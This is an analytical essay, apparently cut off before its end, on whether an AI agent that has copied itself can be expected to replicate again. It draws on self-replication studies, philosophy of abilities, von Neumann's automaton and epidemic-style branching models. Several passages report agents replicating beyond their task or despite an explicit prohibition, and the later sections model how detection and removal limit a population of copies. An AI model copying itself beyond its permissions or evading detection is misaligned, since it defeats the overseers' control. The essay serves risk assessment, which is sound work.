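# Whether an AI that has copied itself once can be expected to do so again

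## The argument and the terms it uses

In discussions of AI safety, self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on a computer without a person doing the work. Most of these systems are agents, which consist of a large language model (a program that has learned from text to produce text) connected to software that lets it run commands and use tools. John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself, and simple computer programs have done so for decades. In tests since 2024, several language-model agents have also copied themselves onto a fresh machine when researchers told them to.

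The identical-copy argument starts from a test in which a system copied itself. The argument is that the copy has the same model and software, so it is the same system and can do whatever the original could, including copy itself. The copy could then make another copy, which could make another, and so on without end. The argument therefore predicts recursive replication, in which copies make further copies without renewed human help. A copy's generation is the number of copying steps between it and the first system.

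The argument has a sound basis, since a computer copies a file bit for bit, whereas animals pass on their traits with errors. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, an artificial life study, Hintze (2026) treats the copying of a model's file as so exact that a lineage reproducing this way cannot evolve, because it has no variation. If a later copy fails where the first system succeeded, the reason is not that the model has degraded.

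### What a running agent consists of

An agent needs more than the model and its software to run, and more of its requirements matter once it has to copy itself.

| Part | What it is | Does duplicating files duplicate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and determines its behaviour | yes, exactly |
| Harness | the software around the model that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes (also called scaffolding) | yes |
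| Instructions | the text that tells the agent what to do | yes, if the parent passes the text on |
| Serving software | the program that loads the weights and answers requests | yes, though it has to suit the new machine |
| Hardware | processors with enough memory for the model | no |
| Network access | a connection to other machines | no |
| Credentials | passwords and keys | the text, yes; a right to another machine, not necessarily |
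| Money | funds for machines and services | no; parent and copy have to share it |

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested an agent stored as a single project folder. The folder held the weights, the scripts that start the model, the harness code, a start-up program and a list of required software packages, which the researchers had deliberately left incomplete. The agent's task was to move all this to another machine and get it running. The folder did not include the passkey for requesting the new machine, which the researchers supplied in their task message. The machine came from a service that the researchers ran, and it had one graphics processor, while the original had seven. A perfect copy of the folder would therefore still lack the passkey and the machine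 needed to make another copy.

An agent that depends on its surroundings can still count as a self-replicator. Hintze points out that no known organism builds itself from nothing: humans need a mate and certain amino acids, and viruses use the whole machinery of a host. But every generation needs those surroundings, and copying the agent's files does not recreate them.

Researchers also differ over how much of the agent has to be in the copy. Here a copy means a running system that another AI system has set up from its own weights, harness and instructions. This definition excludes many well-known models, because they run only on their developers' servers and the agent reaches them over the internet. Pan and colleagues mostly chose models that anyone can download, because a copy that depended on a company's server would stop working as soon as the company switched the server off. *Personality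 Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents such as OpenClaw, describes systems that consist of a few text files and use a model hosted elsewhere. They can copy themselves without touching any weights, but they rely more on outside resources. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, whose copies on weak machines sent queries to models running on stronger ones.

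*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Palisade Research, tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models alongside Qwen, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. A successful Claude run therefore produced a Qwen agent, and the best Claude model succeeded at the task about four times as often as the Qwen model it was installing. The identical-copy argument does not apply to these runs because parent and offspring are different systems.

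### Three claims in one sentence

People use the sentence "AI can replicate itself" to mean three different things. The first is that a system has completed an end-to-end replication at least once, from obtaining a machine to producing a copy that runs and responds. The second is that a copy can itself replicate. The third is that each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before it stops or someone removes it, so the population tends to grow. The average number of working copies each copy makes is called the reproduction number, R.

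Most tests measure only whether a replication happened. In the 2025 Fudan study, a tester sent the new copy a greeting, and the trial counted as a success if the model and its harness were running and responded. Air and colleagues count a run as successful when the copy answers requests, "regardless of whether it can continue the chain", and apply a stricter criterion to chains. A copy that answers a greeting has intact weights and working serving software, but it may lack another machine it can reach, a valid key, enough disk space or any instruction to copy itself again.

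The identical-copy argument is meant to show that a copy can replicate, but "can" doesn't specify how likely or how often. Suppose each copy makes one attempt, with a one-in-ten chance of success. A copy can then replicate, but a thousand copies will leave about a hundred, then ten, then one. If each copy instead makes twenty attempts at the same odds, the population doubles with every generation. The weights are the same in both cases. Being identical to the original doesn't determine whether the copies die out or multiply, because an original that succeeded by luck on its fiftieth try passes on the same odds it had.

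Hintze uses "fitness", a term from biology, for the mean number of viable offspring. Offspring that cannot reproduce do not count, so Hintze checked whether the offspring of small experimental language models had offspring of their own before calling the models self-replicators.

### Ability and tendency

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries, and say that they measure capability. Their success rates therefore exclude runs in which the model refused, which for their largest Qwen model were 77 of the first 124. That is reasonable for a measure of ability, but anyone predicting the size of a population of copies would have to count the refusals.

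*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, concludes that an agent's success rate at replicating itself is "a poor proxy for actual risk". The researchers put agents in charge of an online service and asked them to keep its response time low as demand rose. They did not tell the agents to replicate, but an agent could handle the load by starting more instances of itself. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten of their trials. The Qwen agent started more instances than the job required every time, and the Claude agent never did.

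Replicating in that setting took only one scaling command to the software that managed the machines, so the result is better evidence of whether the agents would hold back than of how skilled they were. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers changed a line of text to forbid the agents to use the machines' resources. OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same weights, then replicated in 20 per cent of trials instead of 90, while Qwen3-32B fell only from 100 to 90 per cent.

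In the replication tests, the tendency to copy comes from people, who tell the agent to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations even as measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. It therefore matters how the instruction reaches later generations. An earlier Fudan study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), told an agent to replicate itself and to tell the new instance to replicate itself. Read literally, that instruction stops with the first copy, which has to replicate itself but not to pass the instruction on. In one of the Palisade chains, the agent forwarded the original prompt in full, so each copy began with the same task as its parent.

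The identical-copy argument is about ability, so evidence about whether any system wants to copy itself neither strengthens nor weakens it. The distinction between ability and motivation is slightly less clear when the prompt tells an agent to replicate, because the agent can copy the prompt exactly. A copy that receives the prompt gets the same instruction, though it may still refuse.

### Who makes the argument

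Much of this debate has used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The term covers acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new obstacles. The group believed that systems with this combination of abilities could have "wide-reaching and hard-to-anticipate consequences". An agent that could copy itself but could not acquire resources or adapt would not meet the definition.

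The Fudan papers put far more weight on the copying itself. In 2024 Pan and colleagues, who had run a short chain of copies, wrote that such a chain "may finally lead to an uncontrolled population of AIs". Their 2025 paper builds the inference that a copy can copy itself again into the definition of the task, by counting a replication only if the copy has the same functionality as the original. They argue that this makes it more dangerous than the tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which an agent installed some other, freely available model. The copy "also holds the potential to further self-replicate", and the other model does not. This claim rests on the identical-copy argument alone, because the 2025 experiment ended a successful trial once the copy had answered and did not test whether the copy could replicate.

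The Palisade paper combines observation with inference. Its abstract states that "a successful replica can repeat it against a new target", which the researchers observed in chains of three steps. They stopped the longest demonstration after the third copy, but add that this last copy was fully operational and could have attacked further targets. That claim is an inference. It is very likely correct if the copy had been given another target, but the copy never had one.

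Popular versions of the argument often include a growth curve. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, supposes that a graphics processor costs a dollar an hour to rent and asks whether an AI can consistently earn that much. If it can, the post predicts something like exponential growth, although the number of AIs will probably level off. But an AI that earns exactly a dollar an hour can only keep itself running, and it must earn more to pay for a second one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a system capable of "reliable" autonomous replication could spread across global infrastructure and permanently escape human control. That argument depends mostly on the replication being reliable, which a single success does not establish.

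Few critics reject the inference outright. Most grant that a copy has the original's abilities but doubt that it will get the chance to use them. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm across a network. The article's other experts add that moving such large files would probably attract notice. Air and colleagues themselves expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable processors. Hintze comes closest to rejecting the inference, by treating whether a model's offspring reproduce as a question for experiment.

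### What turns on it

If the argument is sound, testers can stop at the first copy. One success is then evidence of possible runaway growth, and a company or government can sensibly draw its red line at a single end-to-end replication. If the argument fails, testers have to measure the later generations separately, each with the access, machine and instructions it would really have, which takes far more work than one trial.

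AI companies have changed their views on how strongly to respond to a replication result. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

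In 2025, Pan and colleagues at Fudan credited 11 of 32 AI systems with the ability to self-replicate because each had succeeded at least once in ten trials. If that ability passes from copy to copy, each of the eleven could found a population. Otherwise, the result shows only that each has copied itself at least once, on a machine that someone had set aside for it.

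## What follows from two systems being identical

Set out in steps, the identical-copy argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The original system replicated itself.
2. The copy has the same internal make-up as the original: the same weights, harness and instructions.
3. Anything with that make-up can replicate itself.
4. So the copy can replicate itself.

The argument is valid, since the conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. But premise 1 is the only reason given for believing premise 3. So the only evidence given for a claim about every system with this make-up, wherever it runs, is that one system succeeded in one place.

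The argument extends to later generations by induction, as in a mathematical proof that shows a statement is true of the first case and that, whenever it is true of one case, it is true of the next. Here the first case is the original. If a copy in any generation replicates, its offspring has the same make-up, by premise 2, and can therefore replicate, by premise 3. Premise 2 is fairly safe because computers copy files exactly, so the step from one generation to the next depends mainly on premise 3. Even if premise 3 is true, the argument shows only that every copy that comes to exist can replicate, and a further copy will exist only if the last one actually does so.

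"Make-up" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means the files, premise 2 holds, but premise 3 is doubtful, because files do nothing without a computer. If it includes the computer, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 2 is often false, as it was in the 2025 Fudan study, where the copy ran on a smaller machine than the original. The argument is most persuasive to a reader who takes "make-up" to mean the files in premise 2 and the whole running machine in premise 3.

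### Skill and opportunity

Dispositions are tendencies, such as fragility, that a thing can have without ever showing them. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) defends the principle that two things have the same dispositions if they are exact internal duplicates and are governed by the same laws of nature. This principle is very close to premise 3.

Lewis's example is a fragile glass that belongs to a sorcerer. It is exactly like the other glasses from the same production line. The sorcerer does nothing to it but watch, resolved to cast a spell that will make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. If struck, the glass would not break, but Lewis says it is still fragile because its duplicates are. He uses the case against a simple theory on which a fragile thing is just a thing that would break if struck.

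On Lewis's principle, a copied agent has whatever disposition to replicate the original had. But his example also shows how little that may tell us about what will happen. Suppose a hosting company shuts down any machine that starts sending out model weights. A copy on one of its machines is like the sorcerer's glass, in that it keeps its disposition but has no prospect of replicating. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, discusses a milder kind of interference, in which someone has packed a vase for moving day. The packing keeps the vase from breaking but leaves it as fragile as before, and a firewall can keep an agent from replicating in much the same way, without changing its disposition.

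Some philosophers, including Jennifer McKitrick in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003), argue that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. A key loses its power to open a door when the owner changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. If the ability to replicate is like the key's power, premise 3 is false. If Lewis is right about that ability, premise 3 can be true, but only in a weak sense of "can". The choice between these views hardly matters for predicting what copies will do, because on both views the key won't open the new lock, and a copy may likewise fail to replicate in different surroundings.

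The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes a similar division for human abilities. It compares a trained tennis player on the service line with a racquet to an equally good player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, which requires everything needed for a serve to be in place.

The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, whose theory Clarke examines, separates narrow from wide abilities. A narrow ability is the skill or know-how for an action, plus the physical and mental capacity to use it. A wide ability also requires the means, the opportunity and nothing external in the way. Vihvelin holds that duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same narrow abilities. Clarke suspects that this may be part of what Vihvelin means by "narrow". In that case, it is true by definition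 that the copy has the same narrow ability as the original, so no experiment could count for or against it.

A copied agent has exactly the same skills as the original but may lack its wide abilities, which also depend on opportunity. In Clarke's examples, a guitarist lacks the wide ability to play if there is no guitar nearby, if the only guitar is in a closet that won't open, or if a bully will tackle anyone who reaches for it. Similarly, a copied agent may have no suitable machine within reach, may have no key to the one it can reach, or may be cut off by a defender as soon as it tries to copy itself.

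### Von Neumann's machine

Premise 3 holds in every generation for at least one self-replicating machine, which John von Neumann designed partly to resolve a puzzle. A machine that builds another seems to need both a complete description of the new machine and the equipment to build it. The builder would then have to be more complicated than anything it can build, so each generation would be simpler than the last until one could build nothing.

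*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, explains how he got round this. The machine has three units and a tape that holds a description:

- The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, makes the other two act in the right order.

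X is the machine described on the tape, and φ(X) is its description. The controller first has the copier turn the description into two copies. It then has the constructor build X from one copy, destroying that copy as it reads. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases X. None of this depends on what X is, so X can be the machine A + B + C itself. In that case, A + B + C carrying φ(A + B + C) produces another A + B + C carrying φ(A + B + C).

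Von Neumann's design avoids an infinite regress by using the tape twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as it stands. If the constructor had to build the new tape from instructions, the description would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on forever.

The offspring are certain to be fertile because each receives the description and starts in the same surroundings as its parent. Without the tape that holds the description, a child with all three units would work perfectly but be sterile. The surroundings von Neumann chose were a large container with a practically unlimited supply of the same parts floating in it. He later worked out a version in detail on a grid of squares that all obey the same rules, so every empty region is equally suitable. In both versions, his choice of surroundings guaranteed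 premise 3. He thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad "without telling in what milieu it operates". He also left fuel and energy out of the design, as *From Idea to Reality* notes, and gave the machine no means of repairing itself.

In this procedure, however, the parent can reproduce only once. It starts with one description, which the copier turns into two. The constructor destroys one and the child takes the other, leaving the parent with none. The line continues forever, but it never contains more than one fertile machine at a time (a reproduction number of exactly 1). If the copier makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and the number of fertile machines can double each round, even though the units are the same.

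The design also shows that a child can reproduce without being identical to its parent. Suppose the tape describes A + B + C plus an extra device, D. The parent, which lacks D, builds a child that has it, and the child reproduces as well as the parent did. A child needs the three working units, a tape that describes them, and a supply of parts. A random change to the part of the tape that describes A, B or C will usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce. Exact copying protects AI agents from this kind of failure, but it doesn't ensure a supply of parts.

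Von Neumann warned that if a designer makes those parts too large and gives them too many functions, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". A machine that "reproduces" by snapping together two finished halves has achieved very little. The parts are very large in a test that gives an agent a networked computer with a graphics processor and an operating system already installed. That may be realistic, since many such computers are available to rent, but it means that most of what a new copy needs was there before the agent began.

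### Parts that a machine cannot make

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) uses the engineering term "closure" for what von Neumann took for granted. A factory has parts closure if it can make every one of its own parts, and without that it is not fully self-replicating. Full closure covers matter, energy and information. A system with partial closure stops replicating when it doesn't get a vital input from outside.

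Inputs that have to come from outside are sometimes called "vitamin parts", and the standard comparison is the human need for vitamin C. According to Freitas and Merkle, studies of manufacturing in space found that certain products could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, which leaves 4 to 10 per cent to ship from Earth. Microelectronics are the main vitamin parts for large machines, because making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment.

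An AI agent is an odd case by this standard because it has nearly full information closure, as computer viruses do, but no closure of matter or energy. It cannot make a processor, the classic example of a vitamin part (one that a replicator needs but cannot make), so it has to find an existing one. This need not stop it from copying itself. Freitas and Merkle point out that even a fully closed replicator takes in materials and energy from its surroundings, and only has to manage the supply by itself.

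A copy can replicate only if it has access to everything replication takes, enough is left for another generation, and it can finish before someone removes it. These conditions parallel three questions in a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating lunar factories: whether a factory could make all its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A successful first replication shows that the original had what it needed, but it is much weaker evidence about what remains for the copy.

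The same question arises for the RepRap, a real 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that the first child machine began working at Bath University on 29 May 2008. Its parent had printed all but one of its plastic parts. The child printed the last one, a belt tensioner, for itself in about 20 minutes, and the child worked as well as its parent. Sells (2009), in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, describes this as replication "without degeneracy". This is decent evidence that the child inherited its parent's ability to print parts, although printing one belt tensioner is much less than producing a third printer.

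The printer is limited mainly by its dependence on suppliers for motors and electronics and on people for assembly, rather than by skill. It makes 48 per cent of its own parts by count, or 13 per cent if nuts, bolts and washers are included. Jones and colleagues therefore call it an assisted replicator, as opposed to an autotrophic one, which would copy itself from raw materials without help. Sells thought that a redesign could raise the share to 67 per cent and three new print heads could raise it to 94, and the RepRap project's website has since given a figure of 70. A higher share makes a new printer cheaper and easier to build, but at any of these figures the new printer still needs motors before it can print.

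The number of machines grew quickly, from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 around two and a half years later. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many of them had come from other RepRaps, because people also made them with commercial printers, and the count included machines that could not copy themselves. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) calls the share of owners who print more printers "infinitesimal", and explains that a mass-produced printer costs less. This is one writer's impression in an opinion piece, which gives no count. If it is right, the RepRap mostly failed to multiply by itself because the people it relied on had found a cheaper way to get a printer, a reason that inspecting the RepRap would not reveal.

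Relying on others to reproduce can also work very well. The RepRap's designers took their inspiration from flowering plants such as red clover, which depends on bees. Identical clover plants will readily set seed in a meadow full of bees but not in a place without them. Copied agents might be equally well provided for in a world with millions of rentable computers. One can't tell from the agent's own make-up whether they would be, so one has to study the computers and the people who control them.

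### Luck

The first premise, that the original replicated itself, may describe a fluke. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same weights can produce different actions from the same starting point. In a long task, an early difference can determine the outcome. The weights and the surroundings together therefore fix at most a probability of success.

Someone who has just rolled a six was, in one sense, able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a simple ability and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Nobody would expect an exact duplicate of the person, with an exact duplicate of the die, to roll another six. Vihvelin's narrow abilities also exclude such cases, since they require that a person can succeed without too much luck. Clarke describes a related proposal about dispositions,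 on which a vase is fragile if it breaks in a suitable proportion of the cases where it is struck. Surviving one blow doesn't show that a vase is tough. Similarly, one successful replication doesn't show that a system has the kind of ability that would make a second success likely.

A system that usually fails to copy itself can still succeed once by luck. A system that succeeds one time in twenty has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten trials, which is all that the Fudan team required in 2025. If a system succeeds exactly once in ten independent trials, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about a quarter of one per cent to about 45 per cent. Testing many systems makes a lucky success more likely. If a hundred systems each make one attempt with a one per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed.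 Its copy, in the same conditions, will still have a one per cent chance.

### A better version of the argument

These objections don't sink the identical-copy argument. They show what it leaves out, and with the missing premises added it becomes a good one:

1. The original has a substantial chance of replicating itself in surroundings of a certain kind.
2. The copy has the same make-up as the original.
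3. The copy's surroundings are similar in every respect that matters to replication.
4. Making the copy used up nothing that the copy needs in order to replicate.
5. So the copy has about the same chance of replicating itself.

People reason this way about any two machines of the same model, and they are usually right. But premises 3 and 4 are about the world outside the agent, so comparing files cannot establish them.

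Premise 4 is separate from premise 3 because a replication can succeed in a way that prevents the next one. If an agent's instructions name one particular machine as the target, a copy with the same instructions will try to replicate onto the machine it already occupies. If the original had money for only one more computer, it has now spent it. In both cases the surroundings were suitable until the original succeeded. Von Neumann's automaton avoids this problem only because its container never runs out of parts.

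Restoring the induction requires premises 3 and 4 to hold in every generation, so each replication has to leave the new copy in a place from which it, too, can replicate. Because the copies are identical, every generation has the same skill at replicating. Anyone investigating a chain of copies can therefore take the model's competence as given and concentrate on where each copy ends up.

Defenders of the original argument can reasonably reply that a capable agent can adapt. Von Neumann's constructor can use only the parts that its description lists, but a language-model agent can install a missing program or rewrite a script that fails on a new machine. The incomplete package list in the 2025 Fudan study required this kind of repair. The surroundings may not need to be very similar if the agent can cope with the differences.

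Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* separates two ways in which an ability can be general. A person may have it even when there is no opportunity to use it, or it may work across a wide range of circumstances. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has an ability that is general in the first way but hardly at all in the second. If an agent can replicate in a wide range of circumstances, so can its copies, because that breadth comes from the weights and the harness. Premise 3 is then much easier to satisfy, since the copy's surroundings only have to fall within the range that the agent can handle.

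A sufficiently capable agent could create its own opportunities to replicate, by earning money or by searching for another machine when the first proves unsuitable. Opportunity would then depend largely on skill, which every copy has, so the identical-copy argument is strongest in this case. There would be much better grounds to expect further generations from an agent that met METR's full definition of autonomous replication and adaptation than from one that had only copied itself.

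Adaptation has limits. An agent cannot fit a model into a memory that is too small for it, and searching for a better machine takes time and may fail. What an agent will have to adapt to is also hard to predict. Nehaniv (2005), in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds*, remarks that any software carries an unbounded number of hidden assumptions, which fail one after another as the circumstances of its use change. An agent that copies itself to a new machine changes those circumstances with every generation. It may notice a failed assumption and work around it, where an ordinary program would crash, but a single success on one machine doesn't show whether it can replicate almost anywhere or only there. Ten more trials on the same machine would give a better estimate of its odds on that machine, but researchers would have to change the machine to learn how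 widely the agent can replicate.

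## Mathematical models of whether copying continues

Even if the repaired argument holds in every generation, so that each copy is as likely to replicate as the system that made it, the line of copies may die out. A surname dies out in the same way when none of the men who bear it has a son. Francis Galton posed the surname problem in 1873 and published a paper on it with Henry William Watson the next year. Mathematicians call their model the Galton–Watson branching process and have since used it to model mutant genes, neutrons in a nuclear reactor and the early days of epidemics.

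### The branching process

The process begins with a single system, which is generation 0. It makes a random number of working copies before it stops: none with probability p₀, one with probability p₁, two with probability p₂, and so on. Each copy then makes a random number of its own, with the same probabilities and regardless of how the others fare. The average number is the reproduction number:

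R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

On average there are R copies in generation 1, R² in generation 2 and Rᵍ in generation g. These averages can mislead. If nine lines in ten are extinct and the tenth has a hundred members, the average is ten members per line.

Let q be the probability that the line eventually dies out. The first system may make no copies at all. It may make one, whose line then dies out with probability q. If it makes two, both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q², because the two are independent. Adding up all the cases gives

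q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The right-hand side is the generating function of the number of offspring, written f(q), so the equation is q = f(q).

The equation q = f(q) always has the solution q = 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. Galton and Watson stopped at this solution and wrongly concluded that every surname must die out. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) shows how to find the right solution. The probability that the line has no members in generation 1 is p₀, which equals f(0). The probability that it has none in generation 2 is f(f(0)), and each further generation applies f once more. These probabilities rise towards the smallest solution of q = f(q), which is the probability of extinction.

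If R is 1 or less, the smallest solution is 1 and extinction is certain. The only exception is a population in which every member leaves exactly one offspring, as von Neumann's machine does. If R is above 1, the smallest solution is below 1, and the line has some chance of going on forever. Even then, a disease can die out by luck while few people have it, so Miller calls the belief that an epidemic is inevitable a common misconception.

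### A hundred machines

In a hypothetical example, every copy can reach the same 100 machines. Thirty are easy, and an attempt to set up a copy on one of them succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The other 70 are hard, and an attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Each copy picks machines at random, makes four attempts and stops. The average chance of success is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, so R is 4 × 0.31 = 1.24.

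This calculation assumes for now that the odds stay fixed, as if copies never used a machine up. Each attempt fails with probability 0.69, so the generating function for four independent attempts is f(q) = (0.69 + 0.31q)⁴. Applying f repeatedly, starting from zero, gives the probability that a line has ended by each generation. The first three values are 0.23, 0.33 and 0.40, so 23 per cent of lines end with the first system and 40 per cent have ended by the third generation. The figure reaches 52 per cent by the tenth generation and levels off at about 54 per cent.

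So more than half of these lines die out even though R is above 1. Most of those that die out stay very small, since 37 per cent of all lines never have more than three members, counting the first system. The average line has 8.6 copies in generation 10, but lines that still have any copies by then average about 18.

The number of attempts makes a great difference:

| Attempts per copy | R | Chance that a given copy replicates at least once | Chance that the line dies out | Expected total, including the first system |
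|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 31% | 100% | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 52% | 100% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 67% | 100% | 14 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 77% | 54% | no limit |

The totals are the sum of the generations, 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. With one attempt per copy, a line averages less than half a copy beyond the one that starts it. With three attempts, two in three copies replicate, but every line still eventually dies out, even though any copy in it can replicate again.

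A single line of copies is poor evidence about which of these cases applies. With four attempts per copy, 60 per cent of lines reach a third generation, compared with 40 per cent with three attempts, even though every line eventually dies out with three. Seeing one line reach the third generation therefore shifts the odds towards the higher R by a factor of only 1.5.

Repeating the test on the same machine can make the estimate of R less accurate. Only 30 of the 100 machines are easy, but they account for 77 per cent of successes (0.24 of the 0.31), so a machine on which the first test succeeded is probably easy. If it is, more trials there will give a measured success rate close to 80 per cent, and four attempts at that rate would give an R of 3.2. The copies have to try whatever machines they encounter, easy or not, so their R is 1.24.

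R alone doesn't determine the chance of extinction either. In the example, a copy's four attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the easy machines are all on the same few networks, so that 31 per cent of copies succeed in all four attempts and the rest fail in all four. R is still 1.24, but f(q) = 0.69 + 0.31q⁴, and 86 per cent of lines die out. Miller simulates diseases that spread in the same all-or-nothing way, with each patient infecting either three people or nobody. With R at 0.9, most outbreaks end immediately and a few last for several generations. Copies with identical weights could easily follow this pattern, because a copy's location affects all its attempts at once.

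### Running out of easy machines

Real copies do use machines up. The standard model comes from epidemics, and researchers have long applied it to computer worms, which are programs that spread by copying themselves from one computer to another. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* treats all computers as equally vulnerable and lets an infected one choose its targets at random. If S of the N computers are still uninfected, the chance of choosing one of them is S/N. Every other attempt lands on a computer that already has the worm. The reproduction number therefore falls in proportion:

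current R = initial R × fraction of targets left

If all 100 machines had the average success rate of 0.31, R would drop below 1 once copies had taken 20 of them.

*Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives the corresponding equation for growth over time, di/dt = r(V/N)i(1 − i). Here i is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, r is the number of addresses that an infected computer tries per unit of time, and V/N is the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable computers. Growth is nearly exponential while i is small, because 1 − i is close to 1, and it slows to zero as i approaches 1. In this model, a worm with few suitable targets spreads slowly from the start because V/N is small. This matters for AI agents that need a graphics processor, because Air and colleagues note that only a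 small fraction of internet-facing servers have a suitable one today, though they expect the number to grow.

R falls faster than the simple formula predicts when some machines are easier to take than others. Copies take the easy machines first, even if they don't prefer them, because attempts on them succeed eight times as often. Suppose copies have taken 20 of the easy machines and none of the hard ones, leaving 10 easy and 70 hard. The average chance of success is then 15/80, or about 0.19, and R is 0.75, even though the copies are as skilled as before.

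That figure is generous, because it credits the copies with recognising machines that already hold a copy and skipping them. If all 100 machines were alike, copies that could do this would lose nothing until the last machine was gone. If copies can't tell, they waste attempts as well:

| Easy machines taken | R if copies skip taken machines | R if copies try them again | R from the simple formula |
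|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

Assuming that the copies take only easy machines is a slight simplification. By the time random attempts had captured 20 easy machines, they would on average have captured about nine hard ones too. R would then be 0.79 instead of 0.75 for copies that skip taken machines.

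A more capable agent might find out in advance which machines are easy and try only those. R would start at 3.2, and fewer than one line in 400 would die out if the odds stayed fixed. But there are only 30 easy machines, and the growing population would use them up in about three generations. R would then be 0.40, and further growth would depend on whether the agent could get better at the hard ones. Skill at choosing targets therefore increases a population's chance of getting started much more than it increases its eventual size.

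In a finite world, then, every line eventually stops growing. Miller finds that outbreaks in a large population tend to be either small, because they die out early by chance, or large enough for the disease to run short of people to infect. The extinction probability from the branching process is a good estimate of how often the small outbreaks occur. It is less useful for a pool of only 100 machines, where R can fall below 1 after about a dozen captures, before chance has separated the lines into these two groups.

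### Removal

A copy that has made four attempts need not stop there. It could carry on until its owner noticed it, its hosting account ran out of money or the machine failed. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure (2010)* leaves out the cleaning and patching of infected computers altogether, and describes this as the worst case. With removal included,

R = rate of successful copying × average lifetime of a copy

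If a copy makes one attempt a day at the original odds, it succeeds 0.31 times a day on average. An average lifetime of four days gives the same R as before, 1.24. If defenders cut the average lifetime to three days, R falls to 0.93 and every line dies out.

Extinction is more likely than it was with a fixed four attempts. In Miller's version, a patient infects others at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ, so that R is β/γ. The next thing to happen to a copy is either removal, with probability γ/(β + γ), or a successful replication, after which there are two copies whose lines must both die out. This gives

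q = γ/(β + γ) + [β/(β + γ)]q²

The solutions are 1 and γ/β, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. In the example γ is 0.25 a day and β is 0.31, so 81 per cent of lines die out, compared with 54 per cent before. Some copies now last for weeks and make many others, but a large share disappear before making any.

When R is calculated by multiplying a rate by a lifetime, a copy that works faster raises R only if working faster doesn't get it caught sooner. Air and colleagues list the signs of a replicating agent, including large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and network scanning. Most of these come from the replication attempts themselves. Suppose each attempt has a probability d of leading to the copy's removal, and nothing else does. The copy then makes 1/d attempts on average, however quickly it makes them, and R is the success rate divided by d. At a success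 rate of 0.31, R is above 1 only if fewer than 31 per cent of attempts lead to the copy's removal.

### When one detection affects every copy

All of these calculations treat the copies' fates as independent, so the chance that two lines both die out is q². If each line has a 54 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that ten lines all do is about 0.2 per cent, which makes a population of ten copies look almost certain to survive.

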